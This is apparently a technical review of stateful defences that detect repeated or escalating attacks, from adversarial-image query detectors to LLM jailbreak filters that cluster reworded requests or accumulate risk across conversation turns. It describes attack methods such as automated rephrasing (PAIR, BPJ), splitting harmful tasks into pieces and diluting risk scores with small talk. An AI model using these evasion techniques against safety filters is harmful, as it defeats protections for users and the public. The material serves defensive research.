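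A service would choose a much stricter threshold and accept lower recall. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, a false-positive rate of 1% of messages gives a recall of about 9% at an AUC of 0.76 and about 28% at 0.89, the figure for jailbreaks. The bell curves are a convenient assumption, and the researchers did not measure them.

All of the harmless prompts came from a test of weapons-related knowledge, so they were harder for a filter to recognize as harmless than most of what people ask a chatbot, such as a request for a recipe. The average user would therefore see fewer false alarms than these figures suggest. Biologists and security researchers would not, because their questions resemble the ones in the test.

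More training might raise the AUC further, but it can't supply information that isn't in the message. When the researchers compared how another model, Llama 3 8B, represented the prompts internally, the jailbreaks lay near the refused questions and most of the split questions lay near the permitted ones. Splitting a question into more pieces moved the pieces closer to the permitted questions. Brown and colleagues therefore also built a defence that keeps each account's most suspicious prompts and judges them together.

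## Counting requests by similarity of meaning

The practice of counting similar requests comes from image recognition, where the usual attacks send very long runs of near-identical pictures.

### Nearest neighbours in image recognition

An image classifier gives each picture a label, such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier choose the wrong label. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier finds these changes by trial and error, repeatedly altering a few details, submitting the picture and reading the label.

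Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that stores each user's recent pictures and handles a new one as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar lists to a picture and to shifted, rotated or brightened copies of it.
2. The detector measures the distance between this list and every list in the user's history, and picks out the k nearest.
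3. It takes the mean of those k distances.
4. If the mean is below a threshold, it flags the picture as part of an attack. The service can then close the account, and the detector clears the history.

These are straight-line distances, so a small number means that two pictures are alike. With cosine similarity, it is the large numbers that do.

The researchers set k to 50. Averaging over 50 neighbours keeps the detector from flagging a user who happens to upload the same photograph twice, since one close match hardly changes the mean. But the detector can't flag anything until it has 50 pictures to compare with.

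The team set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of queries if the classifier's whole training set arrived as queries in random order. They noted that a real service might need a lower rate, although some earlier work on detecting adversarial examples had accepted about 5%.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but both triggered many detections. One needed about 325,000 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, and the other needed about 14,700 and triggered 288. Both triggered about one detection every 51 queries, which is close to the fastest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 stored pictures and starts again after each alarm. If the attacker loses an account with every detection, one adversarial example requires hundreds or thousands of accounts. The strength of the defence therefore depends on how much it costs to open an account, and volume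 limits have the same weakness.

### One record for all users

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) removed the dependence on accounts by comparing each new picture with recent pictures from all users. Measuring the distance to millions of stored pictures would be too slow, so the system reduces each picture to a fingerprint.

Blacklight first rounds the picture's pixel values to a few coarse levels, so that tiny alterations disappear. Then it computes a hash of each short, overlapping stretch of values. A hash is a code that changes completely if anything in the stretch changes. A small colour picture has about 3,000 of these stretches. Blacklight keeps 50 of the hashes, chosen by a fixed rule, as the picture's fingerprint, and flags a new picture if it shares more than 25 of them with any stored fingerprint. Looking up matches takes about the same time however many fingerprints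 are stored. The service can delete the stored fingerprints every day or so.

Blacklight rejects a flagged picture instead of closing the account, so an innocent user loses one query to a false alarm. In tests on four collections of pictures, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of innocent ones. It usually detected an attack within two to six queries, but the kind it was slowest to detect took up to 48 on average. It rejected at least 95% of the queries from four of the five attacks tested, and none of the five succeeded within 100,000 queries.

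The earlier detector flagged fewer than 2% of an attack's queries, which is consistent with one alarm in every 51 queries. When attackers continued from another account, between 78% and 100% of their attacks succeeded. Detecting an attack is therefore much less useful than recognising most of its queries, at least when attackers can easily get new accounts.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

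A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures that happen to be alike. When Li and Shan's team lowered the number of shared codes required from 25 to 15, false positives rose from practically none to 0.74% of innocent pictures.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived a ceiling on detection for any given false-positive rate. Their detector flags a query if its encoded distance from an earlier one is at most τ. The derivation uses these quantities:

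- α_fp is the chance that two innocent pictures fall within τ of each other.
- α_det is the chance that a picture and the attacker's altered copy do.
- M is the average distance between two innocent pictures before encoding.
- δ is the attacker's random alteration, and ‖δ‖ is its size.
- K_L and K_U are the least and the most by which the encoder can stretch a distance.

The first step limits τ. After encoding, two innocent pictures are on average no more than K_U × M apart. Markov's inequality says that a quantity which is never negative can exceed τ with a probability of at most its mean divided by τ. The share of innocent pairs further apart than τ is 1 − α_fp, so

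1 − α_fp ≤ K_U × M / τ, which rearranges to τ ≤ K_U × M / (1 − α_fp).

The second step turns the limit on τ into a limit on detection. The encoder stretches the alteration by at least K_L, so the detector can catch the copy only if ‖δ‖ is at most τ / K_L. Combining the two steps gives

α_det ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − α_fp) ).

If the defender chooses a smaller α_fp, the right-hand side shrinks and the upper limit on detection falls. The limit also falls when innocent pictures are closer together or the attacker's queries are more spread out.

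The formula shows the direction of the trade-off but gives little indication of its size. Cutting α_fp from 1% to 0.1% changes the term M / (1 − α_fp) by less than 1%. In experiments with up to a million pictures from each of two collections, Hooda and colleagues found that every gain in detection came with more false positives, and that the trade-off worsened as the attacker's queries spread out.

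The theorem's false-alarm rate is also per pair of pictures, whereas a service compares each new query with every query it has stored. Suppose one in a million pairs of innocent queries match. If matches are independent and the service has stored 100,000 innocent queries, about 9.5% of new innocent queries will match at least one of them. A busier service therefore needs a stricter threshold, unless its detector can use evidence besides the match itself.

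Later image detectors do look for such evidence. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a surveillance camera, which innocently produces one near-identical frame after another. Unlike an attacker's next query, the camera's next frame doesn't depend on how the classifier labelled the last one. Their detector collects similar queries, then checks whether the classifier's outputs are related over time. In their tests, its false-positive rate was at most 6%, compared with 42% for a leading earlier detector. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, link each query to the most similar earlier ones and examine the shape of the resulting network. An attack's queries form an orderly tree, while innocent queries form scattered clumps. They report a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

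### Why text is harder

Programmers used fingerprinting to find plagiarised code and spam before it was applied to images. It works on text because any passage copied word for word produces the same codes. A reworded request repeats few passages exactly, so it would share few codes with the original. Li and Shan's team left language to future work.

Embeddings can recognise a paraphrase, but they also place requests close together when the users need different things. The clearest measurements come from semantic caches, which save money by reusing a model's old answer when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of asking how to pause a subscription and asking how to cancel one. The two questions score as highly similar, but the answer to one is wrong for the other. On their benchmarks, a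 cache with a loose fixed threshold answered between 11% and 34% of all requests wrongly. A human check found errors in the benchmarks' labels, so those percentages are somewhat too high.

A cache should match requests that have the same answer, while a defence should match requests that serve the same aim. Both fail when a small change in wording reverses the purpose, such as from asking how to break into an account to asking how to stop someone breaking in.

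Choosing the threshold more carefully can't fully correct this. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that if an unwanted request is at least as similar to the stored request as a wanted one is, any threshold that admits the wanted request also admits the unwanted one. Such pairs are common because an added condition can change what the user needs while barely changing the embedding. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the similarity scores of right and wrong matches overlap heavily, and that the best threshold varies widely from one stored request to another.

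*TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) measured how many duplicates a strict similarity threshold misses, using pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. At a threshold of 0.70, about 90% of the matches were real duplicates. Raising the threshold to 0.97 increased this to 97%, but the system then found only about a fifth of the duplicates. A defence with a threshold this strict would recognise few rewordings of a refused request.

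Ordinary requests often resemble one another. *InstCache* (2024) tested a similarity cache on English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The cache found a match for 22% of the prompts at a similarity threshold of 0.9, and for almost 18% at 0.95. A second model judged some of these matches mistaken because the two prompts didn't mean the same thing. A defence that blocked every match would have refused about a fifth of the prompts at either threshold.

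### Clustering requests as they arrive

The defence that Sabolić and colleagues tested uses similarity only to decide which requests a second model should read together. They adapted it from the cross-account monitor of Brown and colleagues. Each request goes through these steps:

1. A query classifier, which is a language model with instructions to answer "block" or "allow", judges the request alone.
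2. An embedding model computes the request's embedding, whatever the classifier decided.
3. The defence computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and the mean of every existing cluster, and finds the highest.
4. If the highest similarity is at least 0.6, the request joins that cluster and the defence updates the mean. Otherwise, the request opens a new cluster.
5. When a cluster reaches five different requests, a second language model, the cluster classifier, reads them and decides whether they amount to an attack. In larger clusters it reads only eight, starting with those the query classifier blocked and then taking the most recent.
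6. If the cluster classifier answers "block", the cluster stays blocked, and the defence rejects every later request that lands in it.

The defence rejects a request if either the query classifier or the cluster blocks it. Exact repeats don't count towards the five.

The similarities in the following example are invented. One person uses four accounts to request a scam letter, wording the request differently each time. The query classifier stops the first three requests but misses the fourth. Other people are asking about bread and about scams they have received.

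| Order | Request | Similarity to bread cluster | Similarity to scam cluster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bread recipe | – | – | Opens the bread cluster |
| 2 | Scam letter, first wording | 0.08 | – | Opens the scam cluster |
| 3 | Scam letter, second wording | 0.10 | 0.83 | Joins scam cluster (2 members) |
| 4 | Rye bread recipe | 0.78 | 0.07 | Joins bread cluster (2 members) |
| 5 | Scam letter, third wording | 0.09 | 0.74 | Joins scam cluster (3 members) |
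| 6 | How to recognise a scam letter | 0.11 | 0.66 | Joins scam cluster (4 members) |
| 7 | Scam letter, fourth wording | 0.06 | 0.79 | Joins scam cluster (5 members); second model blocks it |
| 8 | What to do about a scam letter | 0.12 | 0.64 | Lands in the blocked cluster; rejected |

The fourth wording would have passed a classifier that reads one message at a time. Here, it completes the cluster, and the second model reads it alongside three requests that the first model refused. The defence decides before responding to it, so the attacker never gets an answer. But the defence also refuses the person in the last row, who has received a scam letter and wants advice.

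A threshold of 0.7 would have kept both innocent questions out of the scam cluster, if the other similarities stayed the same. The cluster would then have had only four members when the fourth wording arrived, and that request would have passed. A lower threshold would put more innocent requests in the cluster, where they would be treated the same way as the scam requests.

Comparing each new request only with the cluster means reduces computation. Brown and colleagues considered regrouping all earlier transcripts for every new request, and comparing the request with each of them, but found that both took too much computation for live traffic. If a service has a million stored requests in 20,000 clusters, comparing a new one with the means takes 20,000 comparisons instead of a million.

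The second model also runs rarely. If it allows a cluster of n requests, it doesn't review the cluster again until it has at least n + 5 members and has more than doubled. It therefore reviews a harmless cluster at 5, 11, 23 and 47 members, and so on, for a total of eleven reviews by the time the cluster has 10,000 members.

### How well clustering stopped repeated rewording

Sabolić's team tested the defence on 35 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection of requests that models should refuse. They used two automated attacks, Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) and Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). Both repeatedly vary the text around a refused request, and their only feedback is whether the defence blocked each attempt. PAIR could send up to 9,600 requests per behaviour and BPJ up to 250,000.

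For innocent traffic, the team gathered 560,144 real prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations. The table compares how the query classifier alone and the full defence performed against attacks that did not take clustering into account.

| | Query classifier alone | With clustering |
|---|---|---|
| BPJ attack success rate | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR attack success rate | 80% | 9% |
| Innocent requests blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

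BPJ's successes fell from 27 of the 35 behaviours to none, and PAIR's from 28 to three. These attacks are effective against a stateless classifier because they search for a long time, but that search also gives a stateful classifier many similar requests to collect. Once the defence blocks the cluster, the attacker receives only refusals and can no longer tell better attempts from worse ones.

The result doesn't seem to depend on the particular query classifier. With three other classifiers, PAIR succeeded on 7% to 13% of a smaller set of 15 behaviours.

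An attack counted as successful if the defence allowed a message containing the unmodified harmful request. The researchers didn't ask a model to answer it, so a model might still have refused some of the requests that got through. They also chose behaviours that were difficult for BPJ, which favours the defence, since a longer search leaves more evidence. As a check, they ran BPJ on ten easier behaviours. It got all ten past the query classifier alone and none past the full defence, which blocked each attack's cluster within its first five requests. Only one of the 35 main behaviours concerned chemical or biological weapons or drugs, so the test provides little evidence about the misuse that developers worry about most.

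The runs that produced the success rates contained no innocent traffic. On a real service, other users' requests would join some of the attacker's clusters and might make them look harmless. The system shows the second model the already blocked requests first, which should reduce this problem. In a separate test with five to fifty innocent requests per attack request, the attack formed about the same number of clusters at every ratio, which is mildly reassuring.

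### How many innocent requests it blocked

The query classifier alone blocked 35 of every 10,000 innocent requests, and adding clustering raised this to 350. Because harmful campaigns are rare, most of the requests that such a defence blocked on a real service would probably be innocent.

The true figure is likely to be higher than 3.5%, because the innocent prompts were unusually clean. Sabolić and colleagues started with about 803,000 opening messages and removed those that the source collections had marked as toxic. Two models then labelled the rest as safe or unsafe, with a third to settle disagreements, which left about 755,000. Another model kept only the clearly benign ones, removing almost 200,000 prompts that the earlier models had considered safe, including some with mild swearing or role-play. Real users often send such messages, so the researchers describe their false-positive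 rates as a lower bound.

The errors also fall unevenly, because one mistaken verdict on a cluster makes the system refuse everyone who later asks about the same subject, while a stateless classifier's mistake affects only one message. The verdict never expires in this design, whereas Blacklight deletes its stored pictures every day or so, which limits how long a mistake can last.

Adjusting the similarity threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the team's tests, a low threshold merged many innocent requests into large clusters that the second model then blocked, while a high one split the attack into small clusters. Varying the number of requests needed for a review between two and twenty had little effect on false positives. It mainly affected cost, because higher numbers led to far fewer calls to the second model.

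Improving the second model may be more promising than adjusting either number. Sabolić's team used general-purpose models with written instructions and left refining those instructions to future work. Research on caches suggests that training the model would help. Xin and Abouelseoud used a small model to check borderline matches. As released, it helped little and sometimes ranked the matches worse than plain similarity did. Training it on examples from the same kind of traffic raised its AUC from 0.72 to 0.88 on one dataset and from 0.60 to 0.71 on another. A defender shouldn't expect the same gain, because their model judged whether an old answer fitted a new question, which is easier to label than malicious intent.

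A defender can also change what the embeddings describe. The team's second defence compares requests by their text, by a neutral summary that a model writes of each request, and by the internal numbers of a safety classifier. A request joins a cluster if it is close enough on any one of the three. This version also reduced BPJ's success rate to zero.

Sabolić and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt to clustering can defeat the clustering defences they had built, or drive up false alarms. They still call stateful classifiers "a promising approach" to iterative rephrasing. They expect further tuning to help the defender, and note that defences that link requests without embeddings may not have the same weaknesses. Their assessment seems fair, since clustering stopped most attacks that used existing tools unchanged, while a classifier that kept no record of earlier requests stopped few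 of them.

### Why similarity doesn't catch split tasks

Similarity can separate an attack from innocent traffic only if the attacker's requests are closer to each other than innocent requests usually are. In Hooda and colleagues' terms, ‖δ‖ must be small compared with M. Rewordings of one request meet this condition, but the pieces of a split task may not.

If the pieces are as far apart as requests from unrelated users, any threshold will link the same share of pairs among the pieces as among innocent requests. α_det then equals α_fp, and the detector does no better than chance.

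Having a second model read the clusters doesn't help either, because it reads only the clusters it is given. If no two of a task's six pieces have a similarity above 0.3, a threshold of 0.6 will normally send them to six different clusters. Some of those clusters will never reach five members, so the second model won't read them. Each of the others will contain one harmless-looking piece among several innocent requests on the same subject, and the second model will have no reason to block them.

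In practice, the pieces of a split task may be slightly more similar in meaning than requests from unrelated users. Brown and colleagues found that the parts of a cyberattack often share subtle features that come from their common goal. Their monitor uses both this faint similarity and accumulated suspicion scores. Another system, TwinGate, uses a similarity measure trained for split tasks.

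## Adding up risk over a conversation

The turns of a harmful conversation may have little wording or subject matter in common, so a service can record how risky each turn looks instead of what it resembles. A classifier or a set of text patterns scores each turn, and a rule combines these into a single score for the conversation.

### Why averaging fails

The obvious rule is to take an average, perhaps giving later turns more weight. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, explains why this doesn't work. Let turn i have score sᵢ and weight wᵢ, and let m be the highest score in the conversation. No sᵢ is larger than m, so

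Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢm / Σ wᵢ = m.

A weighted average can never exceed the highest single score, whatever the weights. If a service blocks at 0.7, a conversation of twenty turns that each score 0.5 averages 0.5 and passes, just as a single such turn would. Corll wrote nine attack conversations by hand, and five of them averaged between 0.3 and 0.5 even though every user turn in them matched a suspicious pattern.

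An average also dilutes a serious turn. With equal weights, one turn scored 0.9 and nine scored zero average 0.09. Taking the highest score avoids this, but it leads to the same decisions as a filter that judges each turn alone. A plain sum counts repetition, but it never falls, so almost any conversation will exceed the limit if it goes on long enough.

### A risk budget that drains

One compromise is a sum in which old risk fades. The following formula is an illustration and does not describe any particular company's system:

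R_t = λR_{t−1} + r_t, starting from R₀ = 0.

r_t is the risk score of turn t, and λ is the share of the old total that remains after each turn. The service steps in when the total, R_t, exceeds a limit B. With λ = 0.9 and turns that each score 0.3, the total is 0.3 after the first turn, 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.57 after the second and 0.813 after the third.

If every turn has the same risk r, the total levels off at r / (1 − λ), where it loses as much each turn as it gains. With λ = 0.9, that is ten times r. If each turn has a risk of 0.1, the total levels off at 1 and never reaches a limit of B = 2. If each turn has a risk of 0.3, the total would level off at 3, so it passes the limit on turn 11. A filter that blocks single messages at 0.8 would not block any message in either conversation.

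Now suppose a nurse asks a series of questions about overdoses, and each scores 0.25. The total rises toward 2.5 and passes the limit on turn 16, so the budget stops the nurse only five turns later than the attacker.

The table gives the turn on which the total first exceeds 2 for different values of λ.

| λ | Turns of 0.1 | Turns of 0.25 | Turns of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (fast draining) | never | never | never |
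| 0.9 | never | 16 | 11 |
| 0.95 (slow draining) | never | 10 | 8 |
| 1 (no draining) | 21 | 9 | 7 |

With faster draining, neither the nurse nor the attacker is ever stopped. Slower draining stops the attacker three turns earlier and the nurse six turns earlier. Without draining, even an ordinary conversation scoring 0.1 per turn runs out of budget on turn 21. A value of 0.86 would stop the attacker on turn 18 and never stop the nurse, but only because the scores in this example are constant. Real scores vary from turn to turn by far more than the 0.05 difference between the nurse's and the attacker's scores.

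A conversation whose turns all score B(1 − λ) or less stays within the budget, however long it lasts. With λ = 0.9 and B = 2, that is 0.2 per turn. The value of λ also determines how quickly accumulated risk decays. At 0.9, it halves after about seven harmless turns, so an adversary who mixes in enough small talk can stay within the budget. At 0.95, halving takes about fourteen turns, but an honest user also has to wait longer for one question that was scored too high to stop counting.

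Adding up risk helps most when the risk is moderate and persistent. If the risk instead climbs by 0.1 each turn, the budget passes its limit on turn 7, only one turn before the single-message filter would have acted.

*THRD* (2026), a defence that also keeps a running risk score, adds a penalty when the score keeps rising over consecutive turns. Once it has refused one turn, it refuses every later turn without evaluating it. This prevents an attacker from succeeding with a softer follow-up, but a single mistaken refusal ends the conversation for an honest user.

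### Subtracting the normal level of risk

A related method, cumulative sum or CUSUM, subtracts a fixed amount each turn instead of a fixed share. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for detecting a change in a series of measurements. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply it to conversations with this formula:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + Λ_t − κ).

Λ_t is the turn's risk score r_t converted to log-odds, log(r_t / (1 − r_t)), which is zero for a score of 0.5 and grows rapidly as the score approaches 1. The constant κ is the average of Λ_t in innocent conversations. Ordinary turns roughly cancel out, so G stays near zero. Turns that are consistently riskier than normal push G up until it reaches an alarm threshold.

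The difference from the draining budget is easiest to see with plain scores. If κ is 0.25, the nurse's total stays at zero, while the attacker's grows by 0.05 each turn and reaches a threshold of 0.5 on turn 10. But κ is an average over all innocent conversations, most of which aren't about overdoses. If that average is 0.1, the nurse's total grows by 0.15 each turn and passes the threshold on turn 4. CUSUM's fairness therefore depends on its baseline, and a single baseline is most unfair to people whose work is unusual.

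Yan and colleagues tested their system with and without CUSUM on XGuard-Train, a large collection of automated multi-turn attacks. They paired the attacks with innocent conversations on the same topics, so the detector couldn't rely on the topic alone. "Lead" is the average number of turns between the alarm and the first harmful answer.

| | With CUSUM | Without CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent conversations flagged | 7.9% | 13.8% |
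| Attacks caught | 88.7% | 93.8% |
| Lead | 1.11 turns | 1.49 turns |

With CUSUM, the system raised over 40% fewer false alarms, but it also caught fewer attacks and caught them later. It still flagged about one innocent conversation in thirteen. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between false alarms and delay as the central problem of this kind of monitoring. CUSUM has been proven to have the shortest possible delay at a given rate of false alarms, but the proof assumes the defender knows how the scores behave before and after the change, which is rarely true of a new attack.

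### Setting the limit

The limit B in the examples above is arbitrary. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) gives a way to choose it that guarantees a minimum recall, whatever the scoring rule. The defender collects n attack conversations and labels the turn in each at which the model first gave a harmful answer. To stop a share γ of future attacks in time, meaning before the user sees anything harmful, the defender picks the most lenient limit that stops at least (n + 1)γ of the collected attacks in time. With 99 conversations and a target of 90%, the limit has to stop 90 of them. A new attack then has at least a 90% chance of being stopped in time.

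The guarantee's main condition is that the old and new attacks are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If a company hires testers at random from a fixed pool, and the next attacker comes from the same pool, the condition holds, even if each tester adapts during a conversation. It fails if attackers learn where the limit is and change their methods. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* similarly notes that calibration in general may need to be rebuilt after conditions change.

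The guarantee also doesn't cover innocent users. A limit of zero would satisfy it by ending every conversation immediately. Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of innocent conversations the system stops depends on how well the score separates them from attacks.

### Peak + Accumulation

Corll's alternative to averaging is a formula for proxies, programs that sit between an application and the model and check each request. It needs no language model, so it takes only microseconds. The proxy searches each user message for phrases in several categories, such as telling the model to adopt an unrestricted role or claiming that someone has authorised the request. Each category has a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, and a turn's score is the sum of the weights that it matches, up to 1. The conversation's score is then

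score = peak + 0.45 × match ratio + 0.15 × (categories − 1) + bonuses,

also capped at 1, and the proxy blocks at 0.7 or above. The terms are as follows:

- The peak is the highest score of any turn.
- The match ratio is the share of turns that match any pattern.
- The third term adds 0.15 for every category in the conversation after the first.
- One bonus adds 0.2 if the scores rise strictly over the last three or more turns.
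- The other adds 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of messages have more than half of their three-word sequences in common.

Four turns that each score 0.5 in one category now get 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the proxy blocks them. One turn at 0.3 among three clean ones gets 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.41 and passes.

Despite its name, the formula hardly accumulates anything, because the match ratio is the share of turns that match. Two matching turns out of two count as much as twenty out of twenty, and harmless turns lower the ratio. The formula also makes it too easy to block short conversations. If one of two messages matches the role category, the score is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.725, and the proxy blocks a user who may only have wanted to write a play. The repetition bonus reaches the threshold alone, so the proxy blocks a user who submits four lightly edited versions of a long prompt, whatever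 the subject.

In Corll's test, the formula caught 534 of 588 attack conversations (90.8% recall) and flagged 121 of 10,066 innocent ones (1.20%). Nearly all the innocent conversations were real WildChat conversations with at least three user turns. The false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the formula would flag innocent conversations at two messages, a length that every longer conversation on a live service passes through.

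The attacks were much less realistic. Corll wrote nine by hand and assembled the other 579 from sentences in WildJailbreak, a collection of single-message attacks. The sentences came from four of the detector's own categories, so the test mainly measures whether the formula adds up matches correctly once the patterns have found them. The detector caught none of the attacks in two collections written independently of it. One of these, SafeMTData, consists of conversations that escalate gradually in innocent-sounding language, which is where a running score is most needed. Corll considers such attacks out of scope for pattern matching and leaves them out of the headline figures.

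The way the attacks were assembled affected the tuning results. When Corll raised the factor on the match ratio from 0.375 to 0.4, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%. Many of the assembled attacks matched a pattern of weight 0.3 on every turn, and 0.3 + 0.4 is exactly the threshold, so they all crossed it together. Real attacks would be unlikely to score so uniformly. Corll states that the final test used conversations kept apart from the tuning, but the two sets may not have been separate. The chart of the tuning results lists the same numbers of attacks (588) and innocent conversations (10,066) as the final test, and the same recall and false-positive rate at the chosen setting.

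### DeepContext: a learned memory

A fixed formula treats every risky turn alike, and a neural network can learn which earlier turns matter. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, use a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a "hidden state", a list of numbers, from each step to the next. A small language model turns each user message into an embedding that emphasises words relevant to safety. The network then updates its hidden state h:

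h_t = (1 − z_t) × h_{t−1} + z_t × h̃_t.

The candidate h̃_t is a proposed new state, computed from the current message and the old state. The gate z_t determines how much of the old state to replace. It does the same job as draining in the risk budget, but the network recalculates it at every turn and separately for each of the state's 2,048 numbers, so the network can discard small talk quickly and keep, for example, an early question about a particular lock. A final classifier receives both the hidden state and the current message so that a long history doesn't obscure an openly harmful request.

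The team trained the system on about 437,000 conversations and tested it on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 innocent conversations. Its recall was 0.83 and its precision 0.86. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.86 × 0.83 / (0.86 + 0.83) = 0.84.

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18. The two best existing systems in the comparison, the open guard models Llama Prompt Guard 2 and Granite Guardian 3.3, both scored 0.67.

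DeepContext's figures imply that it flagged about 28 of the 800 innocent conversations, or 3.5%. Granite Guardian had a similar false alarm rate, about 3%, but caught 57% of the attacks, 26 percentage points fewer than DeepContext. But a fifth of the test conversations were attacks. If only one in a thousand were an attack, and DeepContext's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 2% and its F1 to below 0.05.

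DeepContext took about 19 milliseconds per turn, a fraction of the time Granite Guardian needed. It raised alarms after 4.2 turns on average, in attacks with a median length of seven turns. Some false alarms came from conversations in which the model was calling software functions, which suggests that DeepContext sometimes misclassified technical complexity as an attack.

### Benign twins

Such a detector can score well without recognising harm if the attacks in its test set differ from the innocent conversations in other ways. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) introduces CRA-Bench, a benchmark designed to remove the most obvious of these differences. CRA stands for "conversational risk accumulation", meaning harm that builds up over turns that each look acceptable. Half of the benchmark's 1,200 sessions are attacks, and each attack is paired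 with an innocent session on the same topic. Every session has eight user turns, so a detector can't use topic or length to tell the attacks from the innocent sessions.

The attacks fall into three families. In the first, the user splits a forbidden request into pieces. In the second, the user wears down the model's refusals. In the third, the user collects facts about a person that are harmless separately but sensitive together.

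Mishra and colleagues compute three signals after each turn. The first, drift, is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the conversation's current state and its original purpose. The second measures how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place, and it rises faster as a profile nears completion. The third tracks the trend in the model's refusals over the last few turns, and is highest when refusals are declining. The simplest detector adds the three signals with fixed weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. Another, CRA-Net, is a small recurrent network that learns from these signals and a few other features, such as reply length.

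The table shows each detector's AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The last column is for a version of CRA-Net trained to ignore which family an attack came from.

| Test sessions | Fixed weights | CRA-Net | CRA-Net, family ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Paraphrased | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Human-written attacks | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

With topic and length controlled, fixed weights did little better than chance. They failed mainly on the third family, where they usually ranked the innocent twins as riskier than the attacks. Those twins were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the software recognised more names in them than in the attacks, which were about invented people.

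CRA-Net's score fell from 0.99 to 0.83 when the researchers had a language model reword the templates behind the sessions, which shows that it had partly memorised phrases. It also did poorly on some attack families it hadn't been trained on. When trained on two families in the original wording and tested on the third, it had an AUC of 1.00 for worn-down refusals, 0.45 for split requests and 0.00 for collected facts. An AUC of zero means that it rated every innocent session as riskier than every attack. With a larger set of five families, training on four and testing on the fifth raised the average AUC to 0.63, but two of the five were still below 0.5. The detector could therefore rate an attacker with a new approach as safer than an ordinary user.

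The test on human-written attacks seems more encouraging, because CRA-Net had trained only on artificial sessions. All the test conversations had three user turns, but the attacks came from one collection and the innocent chats from another, ShareGPT, so differences in style could account for some of the AUC of 0.92. Ranking conversations well is also not enough for a working alarm. At the threshold the researchers had set on their own benchmark, CRA-Net caught 20.7% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the innocent chats. A guard model that read the full transcript ranked the same conversations better, with an AUC of 0.997.

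The paper recommends setting the threshold on innocent traffic instead, and reports that the family-blind version then caught every attack in the five-family benchmark while flagging at most 1% of ShareGPT chats. That result needs checking, because the threshold rose from 0.476 to 0.492 and the paper lists a recall of only 90% at the old value. Raising a threshold can't increase recall on the same sessions. The paper also lists a false-positive rate of 100% at the old threshold. If raising it by 0.016 really does cut that rate to 1% or less, a slight shift in the traffic could undo the improvement.

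### When length gives the answer away

Mishra and colleagues designed CRA-Bench partly because of a flaw in CoSafe, an existing collection of conversations. In their version of CoSafe, every gradual attack has three user turns and every conversation in the comparison group has one, so counting turns is enough to separate the two perfectly. The fixed-weight detector scored an AUC of 0.9999 on this data, but only 0.08 when the team compared the same attacks with innocent three-turn chats.

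In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) measured how much of a detector's success can be explained by one confound, a variable that differs between the groups for reasons unrelated to what the detector should find. They treated each conversation as a path through embedding space, with one point per message, and measured how long the path was, how direct it was, how much its speed varied and whether it looped back.

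The data were 7,525 automated escalation attacks on four models, and 69.6% of the attacks succeeded. A simple classifier used the geometry to predict which attacks would succeed, with an AUC of 0.991. However, the number of turns also indicated the outcome, because failed attacks always ran to the maximum of eight turns, while successful ones stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average. Leaving out the number of turns did not change the AUC. A path with more points is usually longer, so the classifier could still infer the number of turns from the path's length.

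The researchers then kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to six. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. To divide the credit, they assumed that the length and shape signals were independent and followed bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, an AUC corresponds to a distance d between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and the squares of independent distances add up:

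- An AUC of 0.991 corresponds to d = 3.35.
- An AUC of 0.70 corresponds to d = 0.74.
- Length accounts for (3.35² − 0.74²) / 3.35², or about 95% of the squared distance.

Some signal remained even in the first two turns, which alone gave an AUC of 0.61, while the guard model Llama Guard 4 did no better than chance. But 0.61 is far too weak to justify blocking anyone. The trimmed set also excludes attacks that succeeded in fewer than six turns, which made up nearly nine-tenths of all successes. The study shows that geometry can help predict whether an attack will work, but it includes no innocent conversations, so it doesn't test whether geometry can recognise an attack.

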